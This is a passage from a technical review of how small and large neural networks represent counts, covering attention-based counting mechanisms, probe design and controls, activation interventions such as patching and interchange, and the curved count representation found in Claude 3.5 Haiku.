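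The paper's experiments show what small networks learn rather than what they could represent. Transformers with dimensions of 16, 32 and 64, trained on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, got steadily worse as the vocabulary grew from 16 to 512, until they were no better than guessing the average count. Networks with a larger dimension, or with more layers and heads, could handle larger vocabularies, but they also got worse as the vocabulary grew. The paper interprets this as a sharp transition when the vocabulary size exceeds the dimension.

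Behrens and colleagues find a less strict boundary. On the histogram task with 32 symbols and sequences of length ten, some of their networks were almost perfect with far fewer than 32 dimensions. They explain that counts are whole numbers, so some interference does no harm as long as the result stays closer to the right count than to the next one. A softmax that strongly favours identical tokens also suppresses most of the interference. The margin for error shrinks for longer sequences, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

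### What small trained networks learn

Behrens and colleagues vary both the dimension $d$ and the number $p$ of hidden neurons in the MLP block from 1 to 128, and train five networks for each combination. They distinguish two strategies. In relation-based counting, the attention head compares tokens with one another and the resulting count lies along one direction, so a single hidden neuron can be enough. In inventory-based counting, the head only mixes the tokens, and the MLP block has a neuron for every symbol in the alphabet.

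Which of these methods a network can use depends on whether it has a start token. With a softmax, a start token and at least 32 dimensions, networks came close to perfect accuracy with very few hidden neurons. Without the start token, they did so only when $d$ and $p$ were both at least about 32. The head still distinguished identical from different tokens, but its weights always sum to one, so their total could not represent the count. Removing the softmax, so that the head adds instead of averaging, made the start token unnecessary.

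To check the mechanism, Behrens and colleagues examined a 99.9% accurate network with a start token, 45 dimensions and two hidden neurons. The weight on the start token depended on the count. When they fed the MLP block artificial mixtures of the start token's vector and the vectors of two letters, the predicted count changed with the start token's share. In a network without a start token, the prediction for a similar mixture depended mainly on the share of the letter at the current position, as one would expect from an inventory.

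The trained network with the start token doesn't quite match the derivation above. Its head gives identical tokens low weights and different tokens high ones. More matches therefore leave more weight for the start token, so its weight rises with the count instead of falling. This weight also depends on how many other tokens there are, which doesn't matter when every sequence has ten tokens but would give wrong counts at other lengths.

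When a network has the capacity for both strategies, it is unclear which one it learns, and the weights of some networks suggest a mixture. Behrens and colleagues constructed weights that solve the task with only four dimensions, but these weights need very high numerical precision, and none of the trained networks came close to them.

### Larger weights and layer normalisation

The values of $1/(k+1)$ are too unevenly spaced, so one might try to space them equally. Shaffy and colleagues study the tradeoffs of doing so. Their model has one attention head and no MLP block. It counts the spaces in a string of spaces and letters that ends in a boundary symbol, which serves as the reference token. In most of their analysis, the model's count is the dot product of the head's output with a learned vector, rounded to the nearest integer.

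Let $\gamma$ be the attention weight of the boundary symbol relative to that of one space. In a string of $n$ spaces, the spaces together receive the share $n/(n+\gamma)$, and the gap between neighbouring counts is

$$\frac{\gamma}{(n+\gamma)(n+1+\gamma)} .$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the earlier formula. With $\gamma = 5000$, the gap is 0.000200 at a count of 5 and 0.000196 at 50. The gaps are almost equal but tiny, so the learned vector has to magnify them about 5,000 times. For 50 spaces the result is $5000 \times 50/5050 = 49.5$, which is just close enough to round to 50.

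In general, counting up to $L$ requires a magnification of order $L^2$. The model can split this between two vectors, the embedding of the space and the vector that reads out the count, so the length (norm) of each must grow roughly in proportion to $L$.

Real transformers also contain layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and rescales the vector to a fixed length. Models often then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor called the gain. Shaffy and colleagues find that LayerNorm's effect on counting depends on where it is placed, though it might be expected to hurt because it discards a vector's length.

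| LayerNorm | Norm needed to count up to $L$ |
|---|---|
| none | grows like $L$ |
| after attention, no gain | grows like $L^{3/2}$ |
| after attention, learned gain | grows like $L^{3/4}$ |
| before attention, no gain | no norm is enough beyond a certain length |
| before attention, learned gain | grows like $L$ |

When LayerNorm comes after attention, the model represents the count as an angle, and each extra space moves the vector a little further along a circular arc. The start of this arc is straighter than the corresponding curve for the softmax alone, so the model needs less magnification. A learned gain can supply part of that magnification, but without a gain, a single vector has to supply all of it.

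The hard cap in the fourth row arises because LayerNorm before attention bounds the attention scores and therefore $\gamma$. The cap disappears when the model learns its query and key matrices, which the basic version keeps fixed. We can infer little from the cap about ordinary transformers, because they learn these matrices.

A language model's output head scores tokens instead of rounding a number, and Shaffy and colleagues prove that the norms can stay bounded for this kind of readout. The counts only have to be distinguishable, so uneven gaps don't matter. The drawback is that the right count's score may be only slightly above the next highest. In their trained networks, the smallest such margin fell from about $10^{-3}$ for $L = 100$ to $10^{-6}$ for $L = 1000$, and at the larger size only one of three training runs got every input right.

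Training was difficult even where a solution exists. Six networks with rounding, no LayerNorm and a maximum length of 250 each trained for 20 million steps. They were right on about 99% of the test inputs, but only one had an error below one half on every possible input. The norms grew large enough early in training, but $\gamma$ lagged far behind.

### Counts beyond the training range

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* trains networks on sequences of 50 tokens and tests them on sequences of up to 400. Errors rise sharply once sequences exceed the training length. The usual explanation is that training finds a shortcut that only works at familiar lengths. Shaffy and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the norms stop growing when training stops. If counting further needs longer vectors than the model has, no weights with those norms could do it, whatever the training data. They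 call this a hypothesis for larger models. The explanation also applies mainly to the rounding readout, since an output head with one row per number can count with bounded norms.

*Contextual Counting* provides direct evidence for the shortcut explanation. Its small transformers read strings of 512 zeros, ones and brackets, with four bracketed regions, and output the number of ones in each region. In the best network, every 1 first attends only to the brackets before it, which identifies its region. If opening and closing brackets had equal weight, for example, the share of opening brackets would be 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 in the four regions, and 1/2 between them. The averaging that loses the count therefore helps identify the region. A second attention layer then attends to the ones in the chosen region and to the start token, as in the derivation above. The predictions become less sharp as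 the number of ones grows.

Other networks were equally good on the training distribution but used different reference tokens. Some failed on strings of 300 tokens, and others failed on strings with three regions instead of four. For example, suppose a network used the brackets as its reference. Four regions have eight brackets, so with $k$ ones the brackets' share is $8/(k+8)$. With three regions and 12 ones, it is $6/(12+6) = 1/3$. The network would therefore count 16 ones, because $8/(16+8)$ is also 1/3. Any tokens whose number is constant in training can serve as the reference instead of the start token, and accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show which tokens a network uses.

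The networks in *Contextual Counting* could use the order of the brackets because they had a causal mask, which lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. The proof in *Transformers need glasses!* that attention preserves only ratios assumes there is no causal mask and no positional encoding. With the mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector stays unmixed while later tokens' vectors become mixtures. Later layers can recognise the unmixed vector and use it as a reference. This works only if the tokens differ, which is why the mask didn't help with the 50 identical letters.

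*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* tests generalisation most systematically. A network that has never seen more than 50 items may fail at 51 only because it has never had to output "51". The paper therefore compares several ways to teach a network the number words up to 100 without showing it more than 50 of the letter it must count. The table gives the best accuracy over five training runs of four-layer networks for each way of encoding position.

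| Training | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number words recited in order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another letter counted up to 100 | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Counts that start from a given number | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% |
| Ten kinds of token, each counted separately | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 98% |

The first three rows test counts from 51 to 100. In the third, the sequence might begin with 45, and the network has to continue with 46, 47 and so on for each letter. It learns the larger number words this way without seeing more than 50 letters in a row. Only the rotary network came close to solving this task, and its accuracy fell when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences.

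The last row tests longer sequences in which no single count exceeds ten, so it requires selection over a longer range but no new numbers. The paper proposes that these networks compute $1/n$ and $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far, and that later parts of the network derive $k$ from these values. Rotary embeddings probably do badly here because they give more weight to recent tokens, while the method needs attention that depends only on what a token is. No position encoding was best at everything.

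The row of zeros shows that reciting numbers is a different skill from counting. The networks recited the sequence perfectly, which requires only knowing which number word follows which, but this didn't help them count larger sets at all. The two are easy to confuse because some earlier work uses "counting" for a task where the model receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and has to write 12 13 14 15 16. A one-layer network can do this with a table of successors and a check for the end point, without representing how many items there are.

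The two skills would also look different as programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small trained transformers into a dialect of RASP, then remove as much of each program as they can while it still agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. For finding the majority symbol in a sequence, they recover a program based on a histogram, which pools information over all the items. Writing out successive numbers requires no such step. Their method often produces short, readable programs for networks that generalise to longer inputs, but it fails for those that don't.

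## Reading a count out and testing whether the model uses it

When a network has only one or two layers, researchers can compare its weights with a solution they have worked out by hand. For a pretrained model with billions of weights, they usually start from the activations. They try to read the count out of an activation vector, then change the vector and see whether the output changes with it. Sometimes they can read the count but changing the vector doesn't change the output as expected, because later parts of the network may not depend on the count that an earlier part computed.

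### Three kinds of readout

Let $\mathbf h$ be the residual stream at some position and layer, and $c$ the true count there. A linear regression probe turns the vector into a single number:

$$\hat y = \mathbf w \cdot \mathbf h + b .$$

Ait Hou and colleagues and Venkatesh both fit such probes by ridge regression, which chooses $\mathbf w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (c_i - \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf w\rVert^2 .$$

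The second term penalises long vectors $\mathbf w$. Without it, a probe could fit any labels when its input vectors have more coordinates than there are examples. Ait Hou and colleagues have only 520 input vectors per model, each with thousands of coordinates. They also score the probe only on lists it wasn't trained on. They count a prediction as right if it rounds to the correct integer.

A one-class-per-count probe has a vector $\mathbf w_k$ for each possible count $k$ and predicts the count with the highest score:

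$$z_k = \mathbf w_k \cdot \mathbf h + b_k .$$

*RepProbe* argues that any count a linear probe recovers from the final vector was also available to the output head, because the output head is the same kind of linear map.

A regression probe can miss a count that a one-class-per-count probe finds. Suppose a model placed the counts from 1 to 12 around a circle, like the numbers on a clock. A regression probe measures a point's position along one direction, and in any direction some numbers far apart on the clock have nearly the same position. The best regression probe has an $R^2$ of only 0.63 and is typically off by about 2. A one-class-per-count probe is always right, because it can use each number's direction on the clock as that number's $\mathbf w_k$. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a difference of this kind in four models that take images as input. Probes with a single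 output number couldn't recover the count reliably, especially in later layers, but one-class-per-count linear probes scored above 80% on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses.

A feature readout uses directions that researchers have found by sparse dictionary learning, without any count labels. In its simplest form, feature $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(\mathbf h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf e_i \cdot \mathbf h + b_i),$$

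where the dictionary supplies $\mathbf e_i$ and $b_i$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation of every feature at each character count and found ten whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. The readout is the pattern of activity across these ten. On the last word of one prompt, for example, two features were active, one that seemed to respond to counts from 35 to 55 and one that seemed to respond to counts from 45 to 65. The true count was 42, so such ranges are only a rough guide.

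### How large an error a high R-squared allows

Since $R^2$ compares a probe's squared errors with the spread of the counts, the same value can mean very different errors. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the counts, the typical (root mean square) error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2} .$$

For whole numbers spread evenly over $N$ consecutive values, $\sigma = \sqrt{(N^2-1)/12}$. The last column of the table assumes the errors are normally distributed.

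| Counts | $\sigma$ | $R^2$ | Typical error | Rounds to the right count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 150 | 43.3 | 0.985 | 5.3 | 8% |
| 3 to 15 | 3.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 82% |
| 3 to 15 | 3.74 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 26% |

The first row uses the $R^2$ that Gurnee and colleagues report for a regression probe after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probe's error is close to the 5 characters they report for their 150-class probes at the same depth. They take that error as a sign of noise in the representation itself, and the agreement between two kinds of probe supports this. (The counts in their texts aren't spread quite evenly, because every line has a tenth character but only the widest have a 140th. If each line width contributes the same amount of text, the regression probe's error falls to about 4.) A probe for counts up to 150 would need an $R^2$ of about 0.9999 to round correctly as often as the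 probe in the second row.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh's probes exceed the second row's $R^2$ of 0.99. Yet "near-perfect" decoding at 0.99 would still give the wrong integer for about one list in five. The third row is the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where Venkatesh describes the count as clearly decodable. An error of 1.5 is large for a model that answers correctly for ten apples and most other lengths, so the model evidently gets its answer from something that a single regression direction captures poorly. Llama-3.2-1B has the higher $R^2$ but gets ten apples wrong, so $R^2$ doesn't rank models by how well they count.

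### Controls for probes

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. Ait Hou and colleagues randomly reassigned the list lengths among the lists and retrained their probes. Accuracy was 7% to 8%, about the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 lengths, compared with 92% to 98% for the probes trained on the correct lengths. This control rules out errors in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data. It can't rule out that the probes read some other quantity that varies with the count, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and that quantity.

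Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned random labels into a more general test. Their control tasks have labels that only the probe can have learned, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes. High selectivity is weaker evidence for counting, because on lists of one repeated word, a probe that reads only the length would be highly selective for the count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore makes too strong a claim for counting when it states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

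A more careful shuffle can detect a probe that reads length instead of count. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model when patched into another run. Success depends on where in the reasoning the activation comes from, so one of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. For counting, the researcher would shuffle counts only among lists of the same length. A probe that reads length does equally well with real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. This control works only if the researcher has varied count and length separately. Repeated-word lists of the same length all have the same count, so shuffling their labels changes nothing.

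Venkatesh's control is the embedding layer, where the probe has an $R^2$ of $-0.17$ instead of 0.99. The contrast looks striking, but simple arithmetic explains the negative value. The probe takes the vector at the last token of the prompt, which is the same token in all thirteen prompts, so before the first layer the thirteen vectors are identical. Venkatesh tests each prompt with a probe trained on the other twelve, and with identical vectors that probe can only predict the average of their counts. Its error is then $\tfrac{13}{12}$ times the distance between the held-out count and the overall average, and

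$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{12}\right)^2 = -0.17 .$$

This baseline shows that the count can't be read from the last token alone. It doesn't show what the first layer added, which could be the length of the list or the position of its last word.

Another control leaves one count out of the probe's training data. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a regression probe on all lengths but one, and it was right more than 70% of the time on the missing length, whether that was 11, 12, 13 or 14. The probe therefore can't be a lookup table with an unrelated entry for each count. (Venkatesh's probes pass this test automatically, since each prompt has a different count.) But a probe trained on lengths 3 to 10 was never right on lengths 11 to 15, and its average prediction levelled off near 9.9. This is evidence against a representation in which each further item moves the activations by the same step in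 the same direction. The model could still represent the count beyond 10, because a regression fitted to one stretch of a curve can go wrong outside it even if the curve continues.

Testing a probe on a new kind of list can reveal that it counts tokens instead of items. The random strings in Ait Hou and colleagues' lists take about four times as many tokens as common words. If a probe trained on common words counted tokens, it would output about 20 for a list of five random strings. An output of 5 would rule this out. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the count differently in the new lists, as it may have in Dai and Fan's mixed sequences.

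A probe might also be reading the answer the model is about to give. When the model is correct, its answer equals the true count, so only wrong answers can show which of the two the probe reads. For Qwen 2.5-32B, Ait Hou and colleagues' probe recovered the true count in 85% of the lists the model got wrong. A probe trained on the model's answers recovered the wrong answer in only 45% of them, so the first probe wasn't just reading the answer early.

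### How probing failed on line breaking

These controls guard against a probe that seems to work, but a failed probe can be just as misleading. Gurnee and colleagues' unsuccessful first probes for line breaking were single-output regression probes, including one for a mixture of token position and line width. They tried these probes partly to test whether they needed features at all.

A probe trained to predict the wrong quantity can miss a clear representation. Suppose the vectors at ordinary words contain the character count but nothing about the line width, and a researcher trains a probe on them to predict the number of characters remaining. With equal amounts of text at each of Gurnee and colleagues' 28 widths, the best linear prediction from the count has an $R^2$ of about 0.07. The researcher would probably conclude that the model does not keep track of the line, although a probe for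 the count would do very well on the same vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues changed direction after seeing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features increase or decrease which others on a given prompt. The graph connected features at the previous line break to features that predict a new line break. When they examined the attention behind these connections, they found that the strongest feature at the previous line break represented "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the strongest at the current word represented a count of 35 to 50 characters. This suggested that the model represents line width and character count as separate quantities.

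Dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues measured them on texts wrapped at known widths. Dictionary learning had helped the researchers find the features, but they needed the exact labels to identify what the features represented.

### Five ways to change an activation

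To test whether a model uses a count, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In the table, $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace that is thought to hold the count, $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average activation over a dataset, and $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ is the average when the count is $k$.

| Intervention | New activation | Prediction if the model uses the count |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $\mathbf h - P\mathbf h$, or $\mathbf h - P(\mathbf h - \boldsymbol\mu)$ | Predictions that depend on the count get worse, others don't |
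| Activation patching | $\mathbf h_{\text{source}}$ | The output moves towards the source's count |
| Mean substitution | $\mathbf h - \boldsymbol\mu_c + \boldsymbol\mu_k$ | The output fits $k$ instead of $c$ |
| Steering | $\mathbf h + \alpha\mathbf v$ | The output moves further as $\alpha$ grows |
| Subspace interchange | $\mathbf h - P\mathbf h + P\mathbf h_{\text{source}}$ | The count changes to the source's, and everything else stays |

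An ablation can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to counting. The subspace may also hold other information, or the changed vector may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. To guard against this, Gurnee and colleagues also ablate a random subspace of the same size and check that the damage is confined to places where a line break comes next.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the ablated part. Venkatesh ablated one late MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B, a model that answers 14 when counting ten apples. The answer stayed at 14 when zeros replaced the block's output, but changed to 11 when the replacement was the block's average output on lists of different words. The model also answers 11 for ten different words, so the average output may itself have helped push the answer to 11.

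If an ablation has no effect, the model may have a backup for the ablated part. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled part appeared less than a third as important as it was. If two parts were completely redundant, ablating either one alone would change nothing.

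Activation patching is more targeted because the replacement comes from a real input, but its result depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for inserting activations from a clean prompt into a run on an altered one, which tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the original behaviour. "Noising" inserts activations from the altered prompt into the clean run, which tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for that behaviour. If two heads each bring the count to the last position and either is enough, denoising one head restores the answer, but noising one has no effect.

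If a model computes a count by multiplying a share by the list's length, denoising can miss both quantities. Suppose the clean list has 3 apples among 5 items and the altered list has 4 among 10. Patching only the clean share into the altered run gives $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, and patching only the clean length gives $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. Both patches fail if success means changing the answer to 3, the clean list's count, even though each changes one of the two quantities the model uses.

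A patch can also succeed by moving the answer instead of the count. Dai and Fan found a subspace at the final prompt token where patching transfers the answer from one prompt to another and ablation destroys the answer. They conclude that the subspace is a general channel for numerical output, because it fills at nearly the same depth in a comparison task where the model gives the same answers by copying a number from the prompt instead of counting. Without that task, the patching and ablation results would suggest that the subspace stores the count. As a further control on their edits to the items themselves, they patched from a list with the same count, which changed nothing.

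The measure of success can also be misleading. In Venkatesh's ablation with zeros, the answer for ten apples stayed at 14, but the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers moved by 2.25 towards the right one. Someone who looked only at the answer would see no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because it registers partial effects, but they warn that damaging the model can be enough to improve it. If a model gives 14 a logit of 5 and 10 a logit of 3, a patch that reduces both to zero improves the difference by 2 without adding any information about the list. They recommend checking the individual logits too.

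Mean substitution keeps what is specific to the prompt and adds only the average difference between two counts. However, the averages also include whatever correlates with the count in the dataset. In Gurnee and colleagues' texts, a count of 140 can occur only in lines with a width of 140, 145 or 150, so replacing $\boldsymbol\mu_{42}$ by $\boldsymbol\mu_{140}$ could also add information about wide lines. Averaging within each width would remove that information. If the substitution has no effect, later layers may have recovered the old count from positions or layers that the researcher didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues therefore changed the last two words together, in three adjacent layers, and kept the two counts consistent with each other.

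Steering adds the same vector $\mathbf v$, often the difference between two averages, whatever the current count is. If it raises every answer by one, it corrects undercounts but makes correct answers wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues found such a trade-off in Gemma 2-27B. Their best steering corrected about 28% of the targeted errors but reduced accuracy on a control set of previously correct answers from 100% to 35%. A steering vector can also point towards a number word in the output head, which would change the answer without changing the model's internal count.

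If the counts lie on a curve, steering may fail even if the model uses the counts. On a clock face, the step from 3 to 4 points down and slightly to the left, while the step from 9 to 10 points up and slightly to the right. Adding the first step to the vector for 9 therefore gives a vector closest in direction to 8. Averaged over all starting points, this steering vector would have an effect close to zero.

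### An interchange experiment from start to finish

In learned-subspace interchange, also known as distributed alignment search, researchers train a subspace so that swapping its contents has the predicted effect. The four other methods take their vectors or subspaces from simple averages, probes or whole activations. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) applied distributed alignment search to small networks trained to match quantities.

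Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, each of which is D1, D2 or D3. After a trigger token T, the network has to produce the same number of response tokens R and then an end token. With two demonstration tokens, the sequence might be "start D3 D1 T R R end". No token stands for a number. Grant and colleagues left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training and analysed only networks that were more than 99% accurate on all 20 quantities. The main experiments use two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which have to pass everything they remember through a state vector of fixed size.

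Two simple programs solve the task. The up-down program keeps one count, which goes up by one for each demonstration token (D) and down by one for each response token (R). It also tracks the phase, and stops when the count returns to zero in the response phase. The up-up program counts demonstration and response tokens separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs give the right output for every ordinary sequence, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't show which one it uses.

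Interchanges can distinguish the up-down program from the up-up program. Suppose the source is D2 D1 D1, which the network has read up to the third item, and the target is D2 T R, where only the end token is left to produce. Under the up-down program, the source has a count of 3 and the target a count of 0, so moving the source's count into the target should make the network produce R R R end. Under the up-up program, moving the source's demonstration count changes the target from one demonstration and one response to three demonstrations and one response, so the network should produce R R end.

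For the intervention, Grant and colleagues learn a rotation $Q$ of the state vector and choose a number of rotated coordinates to stand for the variable. With $D$ as a diagonal matrix that has ones for these coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the new state is

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\mathbf h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\mathbf h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Suppose that after the rotation one coordinate were the count and another the phase, with 0 for demonstration and 1 for response. The source would be $(3, 0)$ and the target $(0, 1)$. Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives $(3, 1)$, a network in the response phase with three tokens left to produce. The real networks have 128 coordinates, and the swapped subspace has 16 or 64. Grant and colleagues train $Q$ on 10,000 such swaps, separately for each variable of each program, and test it on new ones. A swap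 counts as correct only if the network produces every remaining R and the end token correctly.

| Network and task | Map | Count | Phase | Demonstration count | Response count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate D and R tokens | rotation | 95% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, separate D and R tokens | rotation | 99% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, same token for D and R | rotation | 37% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
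| GRU, same token for D and R | any invertible linear map | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The first two rows are good evidence for the up-down program. In these networks, a count taken from the demonstration phase also works in the response phase, so both phases use the same count variable. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, which suggests that the variable is somewhat graded rather than a perfect integer.

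Grant and colleagues also show that observing neurons without intervening on them can mislead. In an LSTM with 20 coordinates, two neurons visibly followed the count. Swapping both gave the predicted output only 40% of the time, and the errors had no pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single learned direction in an LSTM of this size worked 83% of the time.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. When the demonstration and response tokens are the same, no rotation fits either program well in the GRU. A more flexible linear map fits both programs almost perfectly, because the up-down count is the difference between the two up-up counts, and a map that doesn't keep its directions at right angles can express one set of variables in terms of the other. The high scores show that researchers can control the network through a count, but not which program it follows. As a check, Grant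 and colleagues tried a third program, in which the network's progress advances in steps whose size depends on the quantity. It fit worse, but the flexible map still reached 89%, which suggests that a high score is weaker evidence about the network's own variables when the map has more freedom.

In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream vector after the first layer at the latest response token with the corresponding vector from a source sequence. If later positions relied on a running count in that vector, the continuation should have followed the source. Instead, it matched the original target in 96% of cases. This null result is informative because a running count has no other route to later positions in such a small network. The same result at one layer of a model with dozens of layers would be much less informative.

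These transformers seem to recompute the number of demonstrations minus the number of responses at each step. Swapping the value that a single token contributes, $+1$ for a demonstration and $-1$ for a response, worked in 80% of cases. Grant and colleagues suspected that the networks also used position, so they trained others on sequences with extra "void" tokens that don't count, such as V D V V D for two items. In those networks, the swap worked in 94% of cases. The void tokens vary length separately from the count, as one would when training a probe, but here the test is the network's behaviour.

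### Effects that the intervention creates

Because researchers train the subspace to produce an effect, they may find one that produces it by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. We can give it a count as input. The first unit contains the count but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, and the third carries the count to the output. With suitable weights,

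$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (c, 0, c), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

If the target's count is 3 and the source's is 5, interchanging only the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ increase equally turns the difference of 2 in $h_1$ into a change of 1 in each of the two units. The new state is $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output is $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. This matches the source's count, even though the swap didn't change the unit that actually carries the count. The output changed because the swap used the difference in $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

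Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch. Here, only $h_2$ is left, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the network used the subspace, most of the effect should remain. They also recommend checking whether the connected part varies across ordinary inputs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares a learned interchange with patching the whole state at the same place. In the example, patching both $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(5, 0, 3)$, and the output stays at 3. The paper finds the same contrast in Makelov and colleagues' results on a task where a language model chooses between names. Patching a misleading direction in an MLP block reduced the logit difference by 47%, whereas patching the whole block increased it by 8%. The size of the edit doesn't reveal the problem, because a swap along one direction never changes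 the state more than patching the whole state does.

The comparison isn't decisive, since a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider valid also had a larger effect than the whole state. Wu and colleagues replied that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful. The danger is also more limited for the recurrent networks in Grant and colleagues' experiment. Their state vector is their only memory, so it must contain whatever the network needs to finish the sequence, and an interchange can mislead only about which directions carry that information. In a large transformer, a single layer and position may not contain everything the model needs.

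## The shape of a count in activation space

A probe or an interchange intervention can show that a subspace contains a count, but not how the different counts are arranged in it. Their arrangement determines, for example, how easily a later layer can distinguish 41 from 42.

### Three codes for 150 counts

Suppose a model has to distinguish the counts from 1 to 150. The simplest code uses a single direction and makes the vector longer as the count grows:

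$$\mathbf v_c = c\,\delta\,\mathbf u ,$$

where $\mathbf u$ has length one and $\delta$ is the distance between neighbouring counts. A second code gives each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. A third places the counts along a curve in a few dimensions. For example, the model could use three circles at once, going around them once, twice and three times over the whole range:

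$$\mathbf v_c = a\,(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \cos 3t, \sin 3t), \qquad t = \frac{2\pi c}{150} .$$

These codes trade resolution against the number of dimensions and the length (norm) of the vectors. If noise in the activations requires neighbouring counts to be at least one unit apart, the codes need the following norms.

| Code | Dimensions | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, starting at zero | 1 | 150 |
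| One direction, centred on zero | 1 | 75 |
| One circle | 2 | 24 |
| Three circles, as above | 6 | 11 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 0.7 |

The third circle separates neighbouring counts the most, because each character moves the vector three times as far around it as around the first. Counts that are 50 apart would be indistinguishable on the third circle alone, but the slower circles keep them distinct.

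Gurnee and colleagues argue that representing the count along a single direction requires either very long vectors or poor resolution. Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales all vectors to the same length, which leaves the large counts very close together. For example, if the count is added along $\mathbf u$ to a fixed vector 50 units long, at right angles to $\mathbf u$, the angle between the vectors for 1 and 2 is about ten times the angle between those for 149 and 150.

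Giving each count its own direction makes the counts very easy to tell apart, but it uses 150 dimensions that the model may need for other information. It also works poorly when the estimate is slightly wrong, since the vector for 41 is no closer to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 140. If the counts lie along a curve, a small error still gives a vector close to the correct one.

### The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

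To find out which code Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six components captured 95% of the variance between the means, so the model uses far fewer than 150 dimensions but more than one.

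In the first three components, the means form a curve that resembles a helix. The next three show a more complicated twist. This curve, the count manifold, bends through six dimensions but is itself one-dimensional, because the count alone gives a position on it. Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the vector's projection into the six dimensions as its confidence.

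A regression probe can predict the count well from a bent curve if some direction increases steadily along it, so the probe's $R^2$ of 0.985 doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction. The three circles in the example would limit $R^2$ to about 0.83, because their curve returns to its starting point at a count of 150. The probe's higher $R^2$ suggests that Haiku's curve doesn't close, although the probe could also have used directions outside the six.

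The model also uses this subspace. Ablating it substantially impairs only line-break prediction, and mean substitution within its six dimensions is enough to move the predicted breaks.

### Ten features and one curve

The ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found by dictionary learning cover the same curve in overlapping pieces. Each feature is active over a range of counts, called its receptive field, and for most counts, two features are active. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a particular location.

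The receptive fields get wider as the count grows, so the features distinguish small counts more finely than large ones. Biological brains also represent large numbers less precisely, a pattern called dilation.

The features and the curve describe the same object. With feature directions $\mathbf d_i$ and activations $f_i$, the dictionary's approximation of the count is

$$\mathbf h_{\text{count}} \approx f_1\mathbf d_1 + f_2\mathbf d_2 + \dots + f_{10}\mathbf d_{10} .$$

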